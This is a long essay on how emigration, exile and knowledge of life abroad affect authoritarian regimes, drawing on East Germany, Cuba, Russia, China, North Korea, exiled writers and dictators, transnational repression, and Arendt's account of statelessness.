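Hirschman had mainly treated exit and voice as alternatives, and East Germany fitted this view for forty years. It had fewer open dissidents than Poland, where critics of the regime could not so easily move to another country where people spoke their language. Then in 1989 emigration and protest grew together. Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had watched the demonstrations, pointed out that this contradicted the theory.

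Hirschman accepted that emigration and protest had worked "hand in glove" in East Germany in 1989. He argued that the government's failure to stop the flight showed a "novel, serious, and general decline in state authority". People who had been afraid to protest could now suspect that the police would not stop protests either. People who wanted to stay also had a new reason to speak out, because their friends and colleagues were leaving and the country might soon be past saving.

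The people chanting "We want out" were using voice to obtain exit. Hirschman cited an earlier case from Cuba, where the historian Rebecca Scott found that after 1880 some slaves won their freedom by bringing legal charges against their owners instead of running away. She called this "voice in pursuit of exit".

His explanation is plausible, but there are others. Protest also seemed safer because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had not intervened when Poland and Hungary reformed. In Gehlbach's model, easier exit alone would have reduced protest, so something else must have outweighed that effect. The risk of protesting may have fallen even further than the difficulty of leaving. The government may also have begun to fear emigration more. The party leader Erich Honecker had said he would not shed a tear for those who left, but after his fall in October the exodus tormented his successors.

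In 2003, the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared emigration and protest across East German localities. Gehlbach reports that places with more emigration had more protest up to a point, beyond which more emigration went with less protest, forming an upside-down U. A likely reason is that the first departures show people that their neighbours are unhappy too, while very heavy emigration takes away the friends and colleagues they might have marched with.

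The result combines Hirschman's old theory with his new one, but a comparison of places can't prove that emigration caused the protests. Pollution from a chemical works, for example, might have led to both. Timing also seems to matter. Michel and colleagues cite evidence that places with more emigration earlier in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. Slow emigration over several years could have removed potential protest leaders without showing that the state was losing control.

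Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, went further. He argued that the mass flight gave protesters a focal point, an event everybody knew about and could respond to at once. He also compared East Germany with China, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, and concluded that people can't begin a mass protest against a centralised regime that closely watches them without a trigger from outside its political system. If he is right, such a world government might be very hard to weaken. But the trigger need not be foreign, since a famine or an epidemic might also show people that their rulers had lost control.

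### Was East Germany a special case?

East Germany was an unusual case because it had a richer and freer state of the same nation next door. West Germany gave every East German citizenship on arrival, while most emigrants from dictatorships need a visa, and many have to learn a new language. The East German government was also in a weaker position than its neighbours. Poland and Hungary had reason to remain separate countries without communism, but East Germany had little reason to exist if it had the same system as West Germany. Its leaders therefore found it harder to offer reforms that might have persuaded people to stay.

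This makes the collapse of 1989 a poor guide to what emigration does elsewhere. It exaggerates the power of exit to bring down a regime, but having West Germany next door had also helped the East German government get rid of its critics in the preceding decades.

Cuba also had a rich neighbour, the United States, that was willing to take in many of its people. Fidel Castro's government let discontented people leave in several crises. In 1965 it opened the port of Camarioca, and an airlift then carried more than a quarter of a million people to the United States by 1973. In April 1980 about 10,000 people crowded into the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana, and Castro opened the port of Mariel to boats from Florida. About 125,000 people left within six months. The government put the embassy protesters on the boats, along with several thousand current and former political prisoners, some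 criminals and people with chronic illnesses. It also encouraged mobs to attack those who were leaving, and one man remembered his teacher telling the class to vandalise emigrants' homes after school.

After a riot on Havana's seafront in August 1994, Castro let people leave on rafts, and about 35,000 did. The United States then agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year. In July 2021 Cuba had its largest protests in decades. That November its ally Nicaragua stopped requiring visas from Cubans, which opened a route north. By the end of 2023 Cuba's official population had fallen by more than a million, or about a tenth.

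The communist government survived all these crises, but it is hard to tell how much emigration helped, because the government also arrested protesters and imprisoned hundreds of those who marched in 2021. Emigration did not end the discontent, and people in Santiago protested again over food shortages and power cuts in March 2024. The country was also losing many of the young workers it needed to recover.

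In Russia, several hundred thousand people left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some in the first weeks and others after Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists that September. Estimates of how many stayed away range from about 600,000 to a million, less than 1 percent of the population. Putin had said in March that a "self-cleansing" of society would strengthen the country. Michel and colleagues cite a report from 2021, before the invasion, that Russian leaders thought the Soviet Union had let too few dissidents leave, and that they preferred pushing prominent critics abroad to imprisoning them.

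The Russian police detained some 15,000 people at anti-war protests in the first weeks, and the protests soon died down. Many of the emigrants might have kept the protests going, but fear of prison would have silenced many of them had they stayed. The government made concessions to people it couldn't easily replace. It gave technology companies tax breaks and exempted many of their staff from the call-up, but it offered none of them more political freedom.

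### Comparisons across countries

Studies of many countries avoid relying on one unusual case, but they have to separate any effect emigration has on a government from the effect a bad government has on emigration. Miller and Peters (2018), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, tried to do this with half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. They used each country's geography and its social and economic conditions to estimate how many people would leave and where they would go, then compared these estimates with what happened to its government.

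Autocracies whose emigrants went disproportionately to democracies were more likely to democratize, and they restricted emigration more. Where people were expected to leave for economic reasons, regimes with more emigration tended to last longer and restrict it less. Where emigrants go therefore seems to matter as well as how many leave.

This is better evidence than a simple count of emigrants, but it isn't conclusive. People in a country close to rich democracies tend to emigrate there, but they also tend to trade with those democracies and hear their broadcasts. Some of the apparent effect of emigration may come from these other contacts.

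Rulers behave as if it matters who leaves. Michel and colleagues found that about 82 percent of autocracies restricted emigration without banning it completely. Over the previous fifteen years, about two-thirds had used exit visas, lists of people forbidden to travel, or similar controls.

### When leaving restrains a ruler

Emigration puts pressure on a ruler only if he needs the people who go. East German officials refused to release doctors and nurses because patients would suffer, and the police were less likely to punish professionals for asking to leave. In 1990s Russia, many workers accepted long delays in their pay instead of going on strike. Gehlbach suggests this was partly because their employers dominated the local job market and had little to fear from workers leaving. A ruler with plenty of oil money, or with machines to do most of the work, would also have little to fear from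 losing his subjects.

People also need somewhere to go, which depends on other governments. Castro could open a port, but the boats were useful only because Florida was close and the United States would let the passengers stay. Rich countries have since tightened their immigration rules, which makes the threat to leave less credible and makes it harder for dictators to get rid of their critics.

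Finally, the people who stay must notice the departures. East German officials usually told people who applied to leave the outcome in person, without giving reasons, and avoided announcing refusals around national holidays. Thousands of people left every year with little public reaction. In the autumn of 1989 the departures were sudden and public, and East Germans could watch them on West German television.

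Even then, what people do depends on the risks. The releases of 1984 were also large enough to attract attention, but most people who responded applied to leave too. By October 1989 protest looked less dangerous, and many of those left behind marched.

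## What can exiles do from abroad, and how far can a regime reach them?

Emigrants who want to keep fighting the ruler they left need a haven where they can publish what he has banned, raise money, organise, and maintain a leadership that he would have jailed at home.

Sun Yat-sen, later the first president of the Chinese republic, fled China after a failed uprising in 1895 and spent most of the next sixteen years abroad. He raised money from Chinese emigrants in Southeast Asia and America, and in 1905 he helped found a revolutionary league in Tokyo. Students smuggled its newspaper into China. He was on a fundraising tour of the United States when soldiers mutinied in Wuchang in October 1911. The provinces that then broke with the emperor needed a leader they could all accept, and he became provisional president on 1 January 1912.

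In 1896, the Chinese legation in London seized the exiled Sun Yat-sen and held him for twelve days, meaning to ship him home for execution. A servant took a message to Sun's former teacher, a newspaper printed the story, and the British government made the legation let him go.

### Exiled writers in early modern Europe

Gibbon noticed that Europe's borders sheltered a tyrant's critics, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr explained why rulers could do little about it in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005). Most rulers between 1450 and 1750 wanted to suppress some heresy, he argued, but to silence a writer everywhere they would all have had to agree on which ideas to punish, and after the Reformation they could not. Even Catholic leaders quarrelled with each other. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV fell out with the Habsburgs, the strongest Catholic dynasty, and denounced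 as a heretic the cardinal leading the Catholic revival in England. Thinkers such as Luther and Calvin could therefore play one power off against another. Where church and crown worked closely together, as in Spain, they did keep many new ideas out.

Some scholars gained from this competition without leaving home. In 1666 Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland offered posts to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani. The Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by making him court mathematician (Mokyr 2017, *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*).

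Mokyr thought that a single empire would have had too little competition, but that small, isolated states would also have done badly, because a thinker needs a large audience. Educated Europeans shared Latin, and later French, and exchanged letters and books even when their countries were at war. Times Higher Education's review of *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr's later book on the subject, said that no one state could "turn off the lights". If one ruler banned a book, it could be printed across the border and smuggled back.

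Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, taught philosophy at a Protestant academy in Sedan until Louis XIV closed it in 1681, and then found a post in Rotterdam. In 1682 he anonymously published a reply to a hostile history of Calvinism, and the authorities in Paris had the hangman burn it. They could not reach Bayle, but in 1685 they arrested his brother Jacob, a pastor in southern France, apparently because of the book. Jacob died in prison five months later.

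Bayle went on writing in Rotterdam. His *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697) cast doubt on religious and historical authorities, often in long notes under harmless-looking entries. France banned it, but it became one of the most common books in French private libraries of the next century. Bayle was not entirely safe in Rotterdam. Another Protestant exile, the theologian Pierre Jurieu, accused him of atheism, and the city took away his teaching post in 1693, though his publisher kept printing his work.

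Bayle's freedom to publish did not make Louis XIV any milder. In October 1685 the king withdrew the toleration that French Protestants had enjoyed since 1598, and well over a hundred thousand of them fled. The monarchy did not give Protestants legal status again until 1787.

Voltaire helped overturn a French court's verdict from Ferney, an estate he bought in the 1750s close enough to the Swiss border to escape if he had to. According to Mokyr, he chose the French side because Geneva's rules would not let him have a private theatre. In 1762 judges in Toulouse had Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, executed on the wheel for supposedly murdering his son. Voltaire wrote pamphlets and lobbied everyone he knew at court, and in 1765 royal judges declared Calas innocent. The ruling came too late to save Calas, and few exiles have had Voltaire's money or his friends at Versailles.

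### Exile movements in the twentieth century

After 1945 Poland's communist government censored everything its citizens could legally print. Jerzy Giedroyc, a Polish editor who had spent the war abroad, founded a monthly called *Kultura* in 1947 and ran it from a house outside Paris until he died in 2000. Travellers smuggled copies into Poland in their luggage. In 1969 the police broke up a group of young people who had been carrying *Kultura* and other banned books over the Tatra mountains from Czechoslovakia, and a Warsaw court sentenced five of them to between three and four and a half years in prison.

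Exiles at *Kultura* could also discuss ideas that were dangerous to raise in Warsaw. The magazine argued that Poland should accept the loss of its eastern lands and support the independence of Ukraine, Lithuania and Belarus, which then belonged to the Soviet Union. This outraged many Polish émigrés, but opposition thinkers in Poland gradually accepted the position, and the governments that followed communism made it their policy. *Kultura* had helped to develop a foreign policy for Poland after communism, though it didn't bring down the regime.

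An alternative leadership can also survive abroad without achieving much. The Polish government that fled to London during the war lost the recognition of Britain and the United States in July 1945. It kept appointing presidents and ministers for another forty-five years. Its last president handed the insignia of office to Lech Wałęsa in December 1990, after Poles at home had won free elections.

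The Iranian cleric Ruhollah Khomeini had far more influence from abroad. The Shah expelled him in 1964, and he spent thirteen years in the Iraqi city of Najaf, while pilgrims carried his recorded sermons home. In 1978, Iraq made him leave under pressure from the Shah, and he moved to a village near Paris. This backfired on the Shah, because Khomeini now had good telephone lines to Tehran and daily visits from reporters. He flew home in February 1979 as the leader of the revolution. His government soon began killing its own opponents abroad, which shows that havens can also protect people who go on to persecute exiles.

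### Exile for rulers

Havens can also help to remove a dictator by taking him in. A ruler who expects prison or death after he resigns has a strong reason to stay in power, and an offer of safe refuge abroad may persuade him to leave. In 1986 the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier left Haiti for the French Riviera. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017) reports that 52 countries have taken in at least one dictator since 1946. The most common destinations were the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France. Dictators from the developing world very often chose their country's former colonial ruler.

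In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London on a Spanish warrant. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. The same year, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court (ICC). In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric compared rulers who had presided over mass atrocities with those who had not. Before 1998 the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. After 1998 the rulers who had presided over atrocities were about six times less likely to go into exile than the others.

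The end of the Cold War also gave the great powers less reason to look after fallen clients. That alone should have made exile rarer for rulers with and without atrocities on their record, yet those without still went abroad as often as before. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that prosecution mattered, though the great powers may have grown especially reluctant to host the most brutal rulers.

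By making exile harder, the threat of prosecution may both prolong civil wars and deter atrocities. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric (2015) found that civil wars lasted significantly longer under culpable leaders after 1998, but not before. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, for whom the ICC issued a warrant in June 2011, fought until rebels killed him that October. Krcmaric also found that leaders became about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998, which he attributed to their wish to keep the option of exile. This result is weaker than the one about exile, because it compares leaders before and after 1998 and much else changed in those years.

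A ruler may still find a host if he chooses carefully. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave, even as neighbouring states prepared to send troops. In January 2017, after the United Nations and two African organisations had promised to respect his security and rights, he flew to Equatorial Guinea, a dictatorship outside the ICC. Bashar al-Assad of Syria, whom Krcmaric had listed among the rulers clinging to power, fled to Russia when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024, more than thirteen years into the war.

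Giving a ruler refuge abroad is risky for the country he leaves, since he may plot his return. *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) presents evidence that exiled rulers can make their home countries less stable. Under a single world government, a ruler could not retire beyond his successors' reach, so he would have to trust their promises or stay in power.

### Transnational repression

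Governments have long sent agents after exiles, a practice now called transnational repression. The term also covers subtler ways of silencing people who live abroad. Killing is the best-known method. In October 2018, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, had been planning an online campaign with Khashoggi. Before the murder, Abdulaziz learned that his phone was infected with Pegasus, Israeli-made spyware that can read messages and switch on the microphone. He also said that Saudi police had arrested two of his brothers.

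Regimes can also put pressure on exiles without sending agents abroad. In September 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so citizens abroad had to either go home and risk arrest or live without valid papers. Hong Kong has offered rewards for the arrest of activists overseas. In 2025 its police charged the father of Anna Kwok, a campaigner in Washington, with trying to handle her money, in a case about an insurance policy. Louis XIV's officials arrested Jacob Bayle for the same reason, to get at a relative in exile.

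Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counts physical attacks by governments on people abroad. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents in 2025, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. At least 54 governments have carried out a total of 1,375 incidents since 2014. Thirty governments took part in 2025, according to Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*, and China, Vietnam and Russia were responsible for the most incidents.

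The figures show no clear trend. Straight Arrow News' *1 in 5 national governments crossing borders to silence dissenters* reported 125 incidents by 25 governments in 2023, and Freedom House's *NEW DATA* (2025) reported 160 incidents by 23 governments in 2024. Freedom House takes its cases from public reports and thinks they are a small fraction of the real number. It also leaves out spyware, threats and pressure on relatives, which are cheaper than kidnapping and probably much more common.

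Most of the detentions and deportations require the host country's help. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men, members of a Muslim minority, back to China after holding them for more than ten years, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy foreign minister said the decision had avoided "retaliation from China". In November 2024 the Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye disappeared in Nairobi, where he had gone for a book launch, and reappeared in custody in Uganda. Kenya at first denied helping, then admitted it and cited the national interest and trade between the two countries.

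Governments can also reach exiles through Interpol, which passes police requests among its 196 member countries. A member can request a Red Notice, an alert for police elsewhere to find and hold a wanted person. Interpol's rules forbid political cases, but 45 staff review more than 10,000 notices a year, about one each per working day, and they generally assume a request is honest. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite leaked documents showing that Interpol approved 90 percent of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks. At least 11 of the incidents in 2025 involved Interpol.

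Democracies rarely help foreign security services directly, but they do deport people. In 2025 the United States sent back a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, and Russian police arrested both on arrival. It also sent dozens of asylum-seekers to Iran, including Christian converts and people who had joined protests. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan did not count the people sent to Iran because nobody could establish what happened to them.

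Governments have begun to treat attacks on exiles as a security problem. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement in June 2025 calling transnational repression a threat to national security and human rights. In November the European Parliament urged the European Union to impose sanctions for it. Neither text is binding. That autumn, French police moved a Russian activist between safe houses until they had arrested the men suspected of plotting to kill him. The British government has trained its police to deal with the threat, but in December a former adviser to Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, was beaten outside his home in Britain.

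About a hundred incidents are recorded each year, a tiny number beside the roughly 125 million emigrants from autocracies. But one murder or deportation can frighten thousands who hear of it, and the exiles whom governments pursue are often those with the largest following. The risk depends heavily on how far exiles go and what kind of government hosts them. It is higher in other autocracies, and an activist who flees only to a neighboring dictatorship may be little safer than at home. Since 2014, Thailand has had more recorded incidents than any other country.

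### The right to leave and the right to seek asylum

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. It also gives everyone the right "to seek and to enjoy in other countries asylum from persecution". An earlier draft included a right to be granted asylum, but Britain and others objected and the delegates changed the wording. No state therefore has a duty to admit everyone who wants to leave another, so a person with the right to leave may have no country to go to.

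Later treaties partly closed this gap. States that joined the Refugee Convention of 1951 may not return a refugee to a place where his life or freedom would be in danger because of his politics, religion, race, nationality or social group. The rule protects people who have already arrived, so governments have a reason to stop refugees on the way with visa requirements and patrols. Thailand never joined that convention. It deported the Uyghurs despite having joined the Convention against Torture, which forbids sending anyone to a country where he is likely to face torture.

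These rights depend on there being more than one country. The Declaration promises asylum "in other countries", and under a single world government there would be no other countries.

### Arendt on losing a place in the world

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that something like this had already happened in a world of many states. *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (Arendt 1951) describes the refugees of the 1920s and 1930s. European countries had long sheltered the occasional political fugitive, but this custom broke down when millions arrived. Most of them had not opposed anyone, and their governments had persecuted them for their race or class. Host countries would not naturalise them and could not deport them, since no other state would take them, so the police pushed them over the border at night and neighbouring countries pushed them back. A stateless man with no right to live or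 work anywhere could improve his position by committing a small burglary, because the law had rules for dealing with burglars.

Earlier exiles could found a new community or join another. By the twentieth century every piece of land belonged to some state, and a person whom every state refused had nowhere to go. Arendt wrote that losing one's home and political status could mean expulsion from humanity altogether only in such a "completely organized humanity". Someone in an internment camp might be free to say what he liked, but nobody had to take any notice. Besides facing physical danger, he had lost "a right to have rights", by which she meant membership of a community that would judge him by what he said and did.

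The 1930s support her view in one respect. There was no world government, yet Jews trying to leave Germany found one country after another closed to them. The Rohingya, a Muslim people whom Myanmar does not recognise as citizens, have faced a similar problem. About a million live in camps in Bangladesh, which does not want them to settle, and few other countries have offered to take many.

Arendt's own life is a counterexample, because her opinions mattered to other people while she was stateless. She lost her German citizenship, reached New York in 1941 and wrote the book there before becoming an American citizen soon after finishing it, as The Wilson Quarterly (2016) recounts. She allowed for such cases, writing that authentic political refugees, who were few, could still get asylum in many countries, and that a famous refugee had better chances than an unknown one. She also thought that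 a few thousand Soviet citizens who found asylum after the Second World War had damaged the Soviet Union's prestige more than the millions of refugees of the 1920s. Countries may therefore still shelter the few exiles a ruler fears, even if they turn away most people who need refuge.

Arendt did not think a world government would solve the problem of statelessness. She warned that a highly organised humanity might decide, by majority vote, that it would be better off without some of its members. This doesn't show that a world government would do so, and one could prevent statelessness by making its citizenship impossible to revoke. But anyone it did cast out would have no other government to turn to.

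A government can banish people within its own territory even if it has nowhere else to send them. In January 1980 the Soviet authorities sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov, their best-known critic, to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and posted a policeman at his door. For four years his wife, Yelena Bonner, took his articles by train to Moscow, where she could pass them to Western journalists. In 1984 a court confined her to Gorky too.

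## Do people turn against their rulers when they see how others live?

After Sakharov lost his freedom, his articles could still reach Soviet citizens through Western radio stations that broadcast in Russian. These stations also described everyday life in the West, and people on both sides of the Cold War thought such knowledge was dangerous to communist governments. The forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* contains an extreme version of this idea, that so long as the masses have no standards of comparison, "they never even become aware that they are oppressed."

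People generally know when they are hungry or afraid, but if they can't see how others live, they may not know whether a better government could have prevented this.

### Yardstick competition

Economists have a formal version of this argument, called yardstick competition. Salmon (2013), in *How significant is yardstick competition among governments?*, defines it as the effort of people in office to do well in comparisons that their own voters make, or could make, with other places. Voters need these comparisons because they can't see what a public service costs or whether the government chose the best policy available. Salmon refers to voters for convenience, but he thinks the mechanism applies to nearly all regimes because dictators need support too.

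Suppose a country's economic growth depends on its ruler and on conditions shared by the whole region, such as the weather and export prices. A good ruler adds 1 percentage point to growth and a bad one takes away 3. If the economy grows by 2 percent, the country could have a good ruler in a year when regional conditions added 1 point, or a bad ruler in a year when they added 5. People who know only their own country's growth can't tell which, and 2 percent may seem quite good to them if the economy grew by 1 percent the year before.

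Then they learn that the country next door grew by 6 percent. If conditions had added only 1 point to growth, even a good ruler could not have managed more than 2 percent. So conditions must have added 5 points, which means their own ruler is bad. If the gap lasted twenty years, one of two countries that started equally rich would end up more than twice as rich as the other.

This reasoning works only if the two countries share the same conditions. A neighbour that has just struck oil is a poor benchmark. The comparison can also flatter a ruler, because 2 percent growth looks impressive beside a neighbour in recession.

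There is good evidence that voters in democracies compare local taxes. Besley and Case (1995), in *Incumbent behavior*, found support for this in data on American states from 1960 to 1988. *Yardstick Competition* (2010) examines elections in 104 French local governments between 1989 and 2001. Voters punished incumbents for a high housing tax, but rewarded them if towns with a similar population also had high taxes.

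Salmon also considered what a government would do if people could not compare their country with others. In his model, the government divides its money between economic growth, favours for organised groups such as farmers, and its own purposes. Farmers learn from their leaders what they have received, but nobody can tell whether the economy could have grown faster, so the government neglects growth. It puts more into growth when people can see how other countries are doing. Salmon did not think a society without these comparisons was realistic. Some foreign news always gets in, and he expected that people in a world with only one country would probably set up some kind of federalism, which would let them compare regions.

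### West German television

If seeing how others live turns people against their rulers, the effect should have been strong in East Germany. By the 1980s at least 85 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which was in their own language and showed them goods they could not buy and places they could not visit. Many scholars assumed that this had weakened the government.

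Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested the assumption in *Opium for the Masses* by comparing people in the Dresden district with people elsewhere in East Germany. Hills and distance from the transmitters kept West German television out of most of the Dresden district. They used a survey of 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults, that an East German research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. To reassure people, the institute's researchers gave out unmarked questionnaires in groups and collected them in a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64 percent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the other districts.

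Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime about equally. But people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, which could hide any increase in support caused by watching. Kern and Hainmueller therefore estimated the effect on people who watched only because they lived where they could, about 62 percent of the sample. The basic method divides the difference in support between the two areas by the difference in viewing. If support differed by 0.1 points, the effect on these viewers would be 0.1/0.62, or about 0.16 points.

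West German television made East Germans more content. It raised agreement with "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. Belief in Marxism-Leninism and agreement with the way the government used its power each rose by about a fifth of a point. Viewers were also 0.4 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with what they could do in their free time. Kern and Hainmueller concluded that Western entertainment had made a dull life more bearable. Reports of crime and unemployment in the West may also have put some viewers off, but the evidence for this was weaker.

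Applications to emigrate followed the same pattern. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per thousand residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the district, counties with no reception of West German television averaged 6.0 a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least some, though there were only sixteen counties. Residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish. The mayor and local party officials pleaded with the authorities to leave it alone, reporting that people now had a "more positive" attitude to the state and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. Party youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, but in August 1988 the party leadership legalised most private satellite dishes.

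Dresden might have been unhappier for some other reason, but Kern and Hainmueller found that its living conditions, and its votes in the fairly free elections of 1946, were much like those of other districts. They also found a similar effect in a 1984 survey, including when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception. But people in Dresden knew that most other East Germans could watch, and some of their discontent may have been resentment at missing out. If so, they were also comparing themselves with their neighbours, in this case East Germans in other districts.

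Within a year of the survey, East Germans were marching against the government. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern studied whether West German television had helped to spread the marches, and describe their results in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They collected data on 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990 from police and secret police records and other sources, and mapped the television signal with a computer model. After controlling for more than twenty differences between counties, they found that reception had no detectable effect on the chance of a protest. Kern had also found no such effect in an earlier article, discussed in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). The crowds that fought the police at Dresden station in October 1989 came from the district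 with the worst reception.

However, a comparison between counties can't detect an effect that reached the whole country. People without reception could hear the news from relatives who had it, and the government knew that the world was watching. West German news also exposed the lies state television told to try to cover up the emigration crisis, and viewers who could see both versions disapproved.

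Western television did change what East Germans wanted. Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, compared spending after East Germans had gained access to Western shops. People from areas that had received West German television did not spend more overall than people from areas that had not, but they bought more of the kinds of goods it had advertised heavily. The difference had disappeared by 1998.

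### Foreign news in China

East Germans could get Western television by turning a dial. In China the government blocks many foreign websites, but people can get around the blocks with cheap software. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in 2015. They set aside the 331 who already used such software and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free subscription for eighteen months.

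Only 55 percent of the students who received just the subscription activated it, while 86 percent of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Among students who actively used the software, fewer than 5 percent regularly read foreign news. Fear does not seem to have been the main reason. About 69 percent of the students told the researchers directly that they did not completely trust the central government, and a method that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure.

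Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. They first sent newsletters about foreign news sites, with little effect. Then, over two months, they offered four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the software began to spend about 5.6 minutes a week on the site, and most kept reading after the payments stopped. At the end, 23 percent of the students who had received both the software and the encouragement paid to renew their access.

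These students came to know more about censored events, expected slower economic growth and were more critical of the government. On a scale combining all the outcomes, the typical student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that their trust in the government was 21 percent lower than that of students without access, and that they were 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to plan to protest. In Hirschman's terms, the news increased their interest in exit but not in voice.

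Students passed some of this news on. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang used this figure to simulate what would happen if many more students had free access. Without encouragement to use it, too few would read foreign news for it to spread through the universities. If all of them received both access and encouragement, the whole student population would become informed. The students in the study were an elite group, and about a quarter left the study before the final survey, though leaving did not depend on which experimental group they were in.

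Accurate information about other countries can also improve people's opinion of their own government. Huang (2021) describes flattering stories about life abroad that used to circulate on Chinese social media in *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”*. An account calling itself the Indian Immigration Bureau claimed that Indians got free treatment in luxurious hospitals. One couple set off in 2015 to cycle around the world on modest savings, believing that almost everything except air fares was much cheaper abroad. In the United States they sometimes slept on the street to save money.

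In a 2012 experiment, Huang asked Chinese internet users factual questions about living conditions in rich countries, then gave a random group the correct answers. People who had overestimated foreign prosperity rated China lower than people with balanced views. Correcting them raised their rating of China's situation, prospects and political system by about nine percentage points. Underestimating foreign prosperity had no clear effect on ratings. In March 2020 Huang ran a similar experiment about China's image abroad. More than 83 percent of over 2,000 respondents overestimated how many people in North America and western Europe viewed China favourably. Giving them the correct figures lowered their rating of China by 5.6 points.

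The direction of these changes depended on what people already believed. Students who read about China's polluted groundwater in the *New York Times* learned that things at home were worse than they had thought, while people in the 2012 experiment learned that foreigners were not as rich as they had imagined. Yardstick competition should work like this, since it is supposed to reward a government that does well. But it also means a repressive government with a fast-growing economy has less to fear from honest foreign news than one with a stagnant economy.

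### North Korea

By that reasoning, North Korea's government should have much to fear. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person is nearly thirty times higher in the South than in the North, a far wider gap than that between the two Germanies. North Korean televisions and radios are supposed to receive only state channels, and hardly anybody can use the internet.

Foreign films have reached North Korea anyway. During the famine of the 1990s many North Koreans crossed into China for food, and traders began to bring back videos, and later DVDs, USB sticks and memory cards. South Korea's unification ministry has interviewed more than 6,000 people who escaped. More than 80 percent of those who left between 2016 and 2020 had watched foreign videos, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those who left before 2000. The figures for the whole population are probably lower, because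 most escapers come from the provinces next to China and may have been unusually curious about the outside world.

A North Korean law of December 2020 punishes watching South Korean films with up to fifteen years of forced labour, and distributing them in large quantities with death. A 2023 law also punishes people for speaking like South Koreans. In September 2025 the United Nations human rights office, after interviewing more than 300 people who had left the country, reported that the government had executed people for distributing foreign television dramas.

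These penalties show that North Korea's rulers fear foreign films, but the rulers may be wrong about the films' effects. East German leaders feared West German television in 1961 but had come to tolerate it by 1988. However, watching a film is less soothing when being caught could send the whole family to a labour camp.

In January 2020 North Korea closed its border to keep out Covid-19. It built hundreds of kilometres of new fencing and ordered guards to shoot people who entered the border zone without permission. The number of North Koreans reaching the South fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 229 in 2020 and 63 in 2021, and had recovered only to 236 by 2024. Many recent arrivals had left North Korea years earlier and lived in China, so the number of new escapes is probably even smaller. Smugglers used the same crossings, so closing them also made it harder to bring in films.

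No large protest against the government is known from these years. Every household belongs to a neighbourhood unit whose leader watches residents on behalf of the authorities, so even asking a neighbour whether she has seen the same film is dangerous.

### What officials see

Officials usually know more about other countries than the public does. They travel, see real statistics and can change policy themselves. In 1978 China sent a delegation under Vice-Premier Gu Mu to western Europe, and its members came back struck by how far behind China was. Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming the country's most powerful leader, rode a bullet train in Japan that October. In the southern province of Guangdong, officials were struggling to stop villagers from fleeing to Hong Kong, where people earned many times as much. In 1980 China opened a special economic zone at Shenzhen, on the Hong Kong border, to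 attract foreign investment.

Comparing their country with others can make officials lose faith in their own system, as some Soviet officials did in the 1980s, but it doesn't always. Deng Xiaoping was interested in foreign economies but didn't want to share power, and in 1989 he sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing.

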